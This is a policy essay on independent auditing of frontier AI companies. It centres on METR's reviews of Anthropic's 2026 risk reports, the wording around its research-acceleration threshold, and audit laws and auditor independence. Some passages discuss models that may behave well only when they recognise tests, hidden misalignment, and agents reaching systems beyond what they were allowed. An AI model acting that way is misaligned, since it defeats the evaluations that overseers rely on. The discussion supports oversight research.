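METR set out its approach on 14 October 2026 and applied it in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. The same terms covered METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

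If the invented company redacted the number of tests, its auditor could write under these terms, "We agree that the filter met the limit. This conclusion depends significantly on information that the company redacted." Readers would then know that they have to rely on the auditor's word because they can't check the conclusion themselves. Without the second sentence, they might assume that the company had published all the evidence.

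These terms make it hard for the company to hide that evidence is missing, but they give it a lot of control over which evidence is published. "Any non-public information" is broader than the grounds for redaction in SB 53, such as trade secrets and public safety, and could include information that is merely embarrassing. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration when a company and its auditor disagree about a redaction, which would be a stronger protection.

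An audit may also let a company withdraw silently before anything is published, as METR's spring pilot did. That option may have helped persuade four competitors to take part in something new, but it makes the published results harder to interpret, because readers cannot tell whether a missing company refused to take part or left when the findings looked bad.

Auditors have to protect what they learn, including from their own colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which limit who knows what. An evaluator that holds secrets from several frontier developers is also an attractive target for attackers, and a serious leak could make all of those developers less willing to give access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the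 year and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Private interviews with staff matter because documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. In the invented case, the release record might show that the safety team approved the model, but an engineer could add that the team had two days for a test that needed two weeks. Few engineers would tell an auditor this with their manager in the room. The auditor should choose whom to interview, meet them alone and withhold the notes from the company. The auditor still needs to check what people say against the records, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

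As with anonymous reports, privacy is hard to guarantee in a small team. Staff also need to know in advance what they are allowed to discuss. After the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR, employees elsewhere could reasonably want written permission before speaking frankly to an auditor.

### When methods lag behind models

Some critics think it is too early to talk about auditing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports the aim but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". Financial auditors check standardised accounts, but AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned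 during training to do well on it.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that standards usually take years to update, while AI can change within months. Companies may also learn to satisfy a fixed checklist without becoming safer.

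They answer that an audit's aims can stay fixed while its methods change. American financial auditing works somewhat like this. Its general principles set what an auditor must achieve but leave room for judgment about how. They also want researchers to measure how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. If two competent teams disagree about whether a model is dangerous, readers should not put much weight on either team's conclusion.

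Auditors can make many useful checks using a company's records, without new science. They can establish whether the company ran a test before or after release, whether it tested the version it sold, and when staff first saw a warning. For the Hugging Face breach, such a check could help settle when OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing. Auditors in other industries have long experience with this kind of work.

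This reply is convincing for a company's procedures and fairly convincing for safeguards against misuse, which testers can attack directly. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a company could follow its rules perfectly even if the main test they rely on measures nothing useful. An auditor should therefore give separate conclusions on whether the company followed its procedure and whether the procedure is any good, and should be free to say that nobody yet knows the answer to the second question.

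Cotra wants more of the evidence to be public, because researchers cannot develop safety standards from judgments they cannot examine. This conflicts with the confidentiality that persuades companies to let auditors in. Investors can accept an accountant's signature without seeing the ledgers because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. Specialists in loss of control have not agreed on how to assess it, so a redaction that would hardly matter in a financial audit can leave readers of an AI audit with little more than the auditor's opinion.

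## METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR told several audiences how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's scaling policy has an early-warning threshold for this speedup. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as the point where AI's help with research doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. At that speed, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company has protections ready. Anthropic's private figures for the summer were very close to the threshold, but readers of its public report could not have known that.

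### How Anthropic argues that a risk is low

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 186-page document is the company's second risk report.

The most formal argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight numbered claims. Roughly, Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do serious harm unnoticed, that the misalignment it knows about would do little damage, that undetected severe misalignment is unlikely, and that its protections would probably limit the harm from whatever remains.

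Claim 3 is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, these models' own training, and its alignment tests. It rates hidden misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of the four. Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would not all fail for the same reason. But one limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could undermine several of these kinds of evidence at once.

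A critic can direct that objection at a particular step and ask how the conclusion would change without that step. This is the main advantage of numbered claims over a general assurance that the models are safe. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the argument, but this will not reassure anyone who doubts that such models can be trusted.

In the report, Anthropic published a good deal of bad news that it did not have to disclose. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, revealed an unreleased model called Model 2, and admitted that for 11 months its filters against biological weapons had not covered a large set of contractors' chats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, became moderately more positive about the company, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of the public version could not check that assumption.

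The argument about automated research is less formal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk as low, but was less confident than before because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once models score near the top of a test, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how fast its research was progressing.

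### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR could read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

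Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

"Roughly 2" and "less than 2" both fit 1.97, but "less than 2" also fits 1.2. A reader who knows that the threshold is 2 would take "less than 2" to mean that the company is under its limit, and "roughly 2" to mean that the result is too close to call. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress at the old pace, and nobody can measure AI research that precisely. If Anthropic had thought its estimate equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that it had already crossed the threshold would have been not far below half. Anthropic leaned towards "too high", so the chance was smaller, but still large enough to mention.

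Anthropic could have written, "Our best estimate is just under 2, and the true figure may be higher." This is as short as the sentence it published, and readers would have learned about the doubt that Anthropic's staff and METR already knew of.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

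The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR also learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Someone who tracks only product launches would date each advance too late and miss some entirely. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

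Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those clear enough to set and grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main numerical evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

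| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. An estimate of 1.1 would mean about 13 months of progress, which is barely an acceleration. The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the full range because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so 1.5 is not a reliable lower bound.

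METR considered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later rise. However, the scores of the newest unreleased models, available only to someone with access to the company's internal records, made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

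### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Anthropic could also have sped up by using more computing power or hiring more people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. That share is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

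The interviews help explain the disagreement. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

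Even if the polls were accurate, a 12-fold speed-up at one's own work would not make a whole project 12 times faster. Suppose half a project is programming and half is waiting for training runs. If AI makes only the programming 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54 per cent, of its original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. The even split is hypothetical, but it shows how employees could feel an enormous change while the company moved at less than twice its old speed.

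"Less than 2" and "about 2" can describe different things. Anthropic's public claim compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's main estimate compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI has raised the pace about 1.8-fold, which is under the threshold. If the pace has tripled, the same share gives 2.6, which is well over it. This simple calculation probably understates AI's full contribution, since researchers were already using AI during the earlier period.

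A small change in the definition can therefore put Anthropic on either side of its own threshold. Anthropic also updated the threshold between its February and August reports, which makes the reports harder to compare.

### Low risk, but perhaps over the threshold

On 5 November, the same day as its larger study, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it was "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then.

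These two conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which is useful only if it comes while the danger is still small. By writing "plausible," METR left open the possibility that Anthropic was right about July, so the review is stronger evidence that the public report sounded too certain than that its conclusion was wrong.

Readers learned of this doubt about 12 weeks after Anthropic published the report and just over 16 weeks after the date the report covered. If the company was moving twice as fast as before, in those 16 weeks it made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. Even a careful outside review can be out of date when it is published if it takes a few months.

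### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the threshold in a prospectus. In an amended version, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it filed a second amendment announcing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes both filings and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic dated 9 November.

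| Date in 2026 | Reader | What Anthropic or METR wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | METR, in the private risk report | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| 14 August | The public, in the risk report | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 5 November | The public, in METR's review | "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" |
| 9 November | Customers and the public, in the system card | Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
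| 10 November | Investors, in the amended filing | Threshold met, given "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |

Someone who read only the system card would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, while an investor reading the filing a day later would have concluded the opposite. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by adding a sentence to the card about the wider trend.

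Investors got the plainest answer. A company can be sued over a misleading prospectus, so its lawyers have a strong reason to disclose a doubtful case early. SB 53's penalties for misleading statements are much smaller.

The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the filing, but new internal results or cautious lawyers could have led to the same filing. Anthropic knew METR's findings by 5 November because it had to read the assessment before publication to decide what to redact. It based its decision on future models, not those it had in July, so it did not concede METR's point about the August report. METR had also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which fits Anthropic's expectation.

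Most people probably heard about the study through the news. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is a fair one-sentence summary, but it omits that the finding is limited to well-specified tasks and that the estimates vary widely. A model that solves more tasks with clear answers may not have improved as much at deciding which experiment to run next. AP could have added the range in a few words, such as "though the figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3".

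### What METR could learn with less access

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, on more restrictive terms. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of the February report, for which Anthropic had shared some additional private material. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

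METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. A company's conclusion can thus be right even when its argument is poor. A reviewer who published only "we agree" would hide this, and the company would have less reason to improve its next report.

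METR also advised Anthropic to report more sources of evidence, especially ones that could act as leading indicators. By August, Anthropic's private report included such indicators, and METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of them.

The review of the misalignment section, published on 20 October, was the most restricted of the three exercises. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and did not change their conclusions.

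A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its findings, for instance whether four "unlikely" findings justify a "very unlikely" one. The reviewer needs the underlying records to find out whether Anthropic ran a test properly or left out a bad result. Comparing Anthropic's private and public wording also required the private version, so access to even one confidential document can be valuable.

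The veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it. If a company can block any review it dislikes, the published reviews will tend to be favourable, and readers can't tell how many it blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues dealt with this as well as they could by disclosing the veto at the top of the review. In the November study, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could only redact information.

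### Employee-like access

Anthropic announced METR's "employee-like access" on 15 October, two months after the study of research speed. Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

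Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The study of research speed suggests that the arrangement can do this for METR. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The arrangement does less for outsiders, who cannot repeat METR's analysis without the unreleased models' scores or judge how well METR interpreted evidence they cannot see.

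### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic said it withheld the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than most companies have for withholding evidence, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods that speed it up would spread the danger. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

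Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and complained that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

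That complaint is serious because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the estimate may depend on who reads it. METR's own team did not agree unanimously, and another group of experts might have settled on 1.5 or 2.5. Anthropic could test this by letting a second evaluator study the same records under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own estimate.

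The redactions also do not explain the wording of the public report in August. Anthropic's private remark that it might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 contains no training method, benchmark score or figure for computing power, so a competitor could not have used the remark to go faster.

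## Who must be audited and what keeps auditors independent

Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer, negotiated the terms and could have decided not to have a review. No American law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to have an audit. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have one from 2028, but the upcoming rules mostly let the company choose and pay its auditor.

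### Illinois's annual audit

The enacted text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to register from January 2027. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and would need an auditor from April. The text supports the dates in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which both say the act starts on 1 January 2027, with a later date for audits. The law firm Cooley instead gives 1 January 2028 for the whole act.

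The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company must "annually retain" an auditor and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The first public report might therefore not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

The statute limits the audit to one section of the act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use and misleading statements. Cooley describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act. The rules on whistleblowers and the deadlines for incident reports are in other sections, so an auditor could properly give a clean report to a company that had ignored an anonymous complaint for a year.

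The auditor must judge whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. Companies that must follow their published frameworks already have a reason to avoid precise promises, and audits strengthen that reason by making broken promises more likely to be discovered.

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", few of which exist for frontier AI, and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's results. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells advice to the developer could serve as its auditor. The act does not require auditors to be licensed or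 rotated, and its penalties apply to developers, not to an auditor who signs a false report.

Even state officials may see only part of the report, because the company sends them the redacted copy and any access they request is also subject to redaction. A company that skips its first audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an audit at their second-lowest assurance level would cost.

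### California, Virginia and Europe

California legislators dropped audits from SB 53 but have tried to build a market for them through other bills. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. In Virginia, HB 797 took up the idea of independent verification organisations in 2026. None of these bills had created a duty like Illinois's by July, when Levi and colleagues called Illinois unique in requiring an independent audit.

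The European code of practice requires companies that sign it to bring in outside evaluators, who test the model rather than audit the company. The code makes an exception if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. That exception is realistic given how few evaluators there are, but it also gives companies some reason not to search very hard. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

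Vietnam's AI law also requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley. That duty depends on how people use a system, whereas Illinois's depends on computing power and revenue.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. It had not reached the House floor by mid-September. None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the floor either, according to Saxena's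 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The audit requirement is worded almost the same as the one in Illinois. Because it counts spending, the act would cover a heavily funded start-up that sells too little to fall under the Illinois law.

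Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the company's protections are good enough, including those for models it uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to say whether that response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

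Officials could read the unredacted IVO report and overrule excessive redactions in the public one. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a company that refused to hire an IVO for a month could owe $30 million.

The weak point is the IVO's standard, which would treat protections as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. It would pass if the chance of disaster were 1 per cent, an expected loss of $50 billion, but fail if the chance were 3 per cent, an expected loss of $150 billion. Nobody can currently tell a 1 per cent risk of this kind from a 3 per cent one, so the result would depend heavily on who made the estimate. The bill would also let the company choose any licensed IVO.

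### The White House pledges

Illinois imposed a duty on companies, whereas the White House has asked them for promises. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when it unveiled its accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September. The accord had no dates, but on 3 December officials met the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and announced some dates.

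According to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team by 31 December 2026, both to monitor model safety. By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

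Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators working inside the company and might count them as their auditors. Still, the pledges take effect a year before Illinois's duty does, and a board committee that asks to see the auditor's contract could learn a lot from it.

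| Rule | Whom it covers | What the outsider checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, every year | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign, for models with systemic risk | The model | In effect; signing is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years | Compliance with the company's framework, every year | Bill; not on the House floor by mid-September 2026 |
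| FRONTIER Act, verification | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over three years | Whether protections are adequate, at least every six months | Same bill |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Model safety | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

### When the company chooses and pays

A company that picks its auditor can also replace it. Suppose an auditor makes $300,000 a year in profit from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, for $1.5 million in all. If an honest but damaging report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 50 per cent, publishing it costs the auditor $600,000 in expected profit. This puts pressure on the auditor even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the contract. Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, but this does not remove the pressure, because the auditor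 could still lose future fees.

Such pressure can raise bond ratings. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied what happened after Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1974. Its rival Moody's already charged issuers and had been rating the same bonds higher. After the change, Standard & Poor's ratings rose and the gap closed.

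An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but it needed Anthropic's consent to do the study and will need it again for any future one. For a small nonprofit whose research depends on seeing unreleased models, losing access could hurt more than losing a fee. Rules about payment don't remove this dependence. A legal right of access would help, provided that the company could not choose a different auditor instead.

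### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

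They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system, which ran for two years. In those plants:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, not from the plant.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the readings had been.

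The other plants went on hiring and paying auditors as before. The researchers sent engineers to measure pollution there too, and compared their measurements with the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, as though the auditors had decided the plants would pass and then chosen readings to fit.

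Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors. The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly 28 per cent, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

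The researchers changed everything at once, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. Random assignment without the repeat visits might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy. The repeat visits also relied on an instrument that gives two competent people the same reading, which AI auditors often lack. A second auditor could rerun the invented company's 1,000 weapons tests, check the date of the release decision and count the successful attempts. But a second opinion on whether a model has hidden aims would be much harder to use as a check on the first, because honest experts might well disagree.

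Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, so no plant could easily guess which auditor it would get. With perhaps half a dozen AI companies and not many more qualified evaluators, random assignment would sometimes send a team that a developer had good reason to distrust, such as one that included a competitor's former employees. A workable version might give each side a limited right to object, then draw at random from the remaining auditors.

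### Technology audits in New York and Europe

New York City was early to require audits of AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because an employer may decide that its software plays too small a part in hiring to count, and it need not tell anyone. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that has no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law.

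The city was also missing potential violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

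The audits are narrow in scope. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the auditor divides 30 by 40 and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people working on these audits. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime, partly because it left unclear who counted as an independent auditor.

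This problem is less severe in Illinois because its law covers few companies and the state must publish a list of the large developers that have registered. From 2028, anyone will be able to compare the list with the companies' websites and see which ones have not posted an audit report.

The European Union's Digital Services Act also makes it harder for companies to avoid audits, since the European Commission names the very large platforms and search engines that it covers. Each pays for a yearly audit of its compliance. The auditor must not have provided related consulting in the previous 12 months, must not take a fee that depends on the result, and must be replaced by another firm after ten years. These rules are stricter than Illinois's, but the platform still chooses its auditor. In *Taming the Few* (2021), written while the law was a draft, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt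 warned that a few rich platforms hiring from a small market of auditors could capture them.

The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them from large accounting firms. They contained plenty of criticism, so the auditors had not just approved whatever they were shown. They had more trouble deciding what to measure. The act uses terms such as "timely" and "diligent", and the detailed audit rules have platforms supply the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. An auditor can confirm that a platform met its own seven-day target for answering complaints without asking whether seven days is too long. AI auditors in Illinois will face the same problem, because each company will write the framework it is audited against.

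The Commission conducts its own investigations rather than relying on these audits alone. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, followed one such investigation.

### Ways to protect auditors' independence

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment and random assignment | Fear of losing the client | Poor work, unless somebody re-checks it |
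| Rotation | Friendship and habit | The company's choice of the next auditor |
| Licensing | Unqualified or compromised entrants | Competition to please clients among those with licences |
| A supervisor of auditors | Careless or dishonest reports | Need for a supervisor who understands the subject |
| Government auditors | Dependence on fees | Political pressure, low pay, limited staff |

Pooled payment has the best evidence behind it, and Illinois already has part of the payment system in place. The state will charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the act. The legislature could add audit costs to that charge and have the emergency management agency assign the auditors. Developers would pay about as much as before but could no longer dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news.

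Evidence from factory audits gives some support for rotating auditors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 audits of suppliers to global brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before. Some factories may have fixed their problems between visits, but familiarity probably played a part. Rotation is unusually disruptive in frontier AI because a new team may need months to learn how a company's systems work. Replacing the lead auditor every few years, while keeping some of the team, would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole firm.

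Licensing keeps out the worst auditors but may not make the rest strict. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) found that licensed garages testing car emissions in New York State passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, because a driver who fails at one garage can go to another. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the market for IVOs is "competitive and robust". As long as developers choose their own verifiers, more competition could make the verifiers more lenient.

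The bill does give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, because an IVO would lose its licence if a company it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair. But the bill would also make IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would enter the market if one missed danger could bankrupt them, but this immunity would leave the government to do nearly all the disciplining.

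Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted such services and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to report weaknesses in their clients' controls and doubts about those clients' survival. A similar supervisor for AI audits could reopen a few files each year and repeat the tests, but neither Illinois nor the White House accord provides one.

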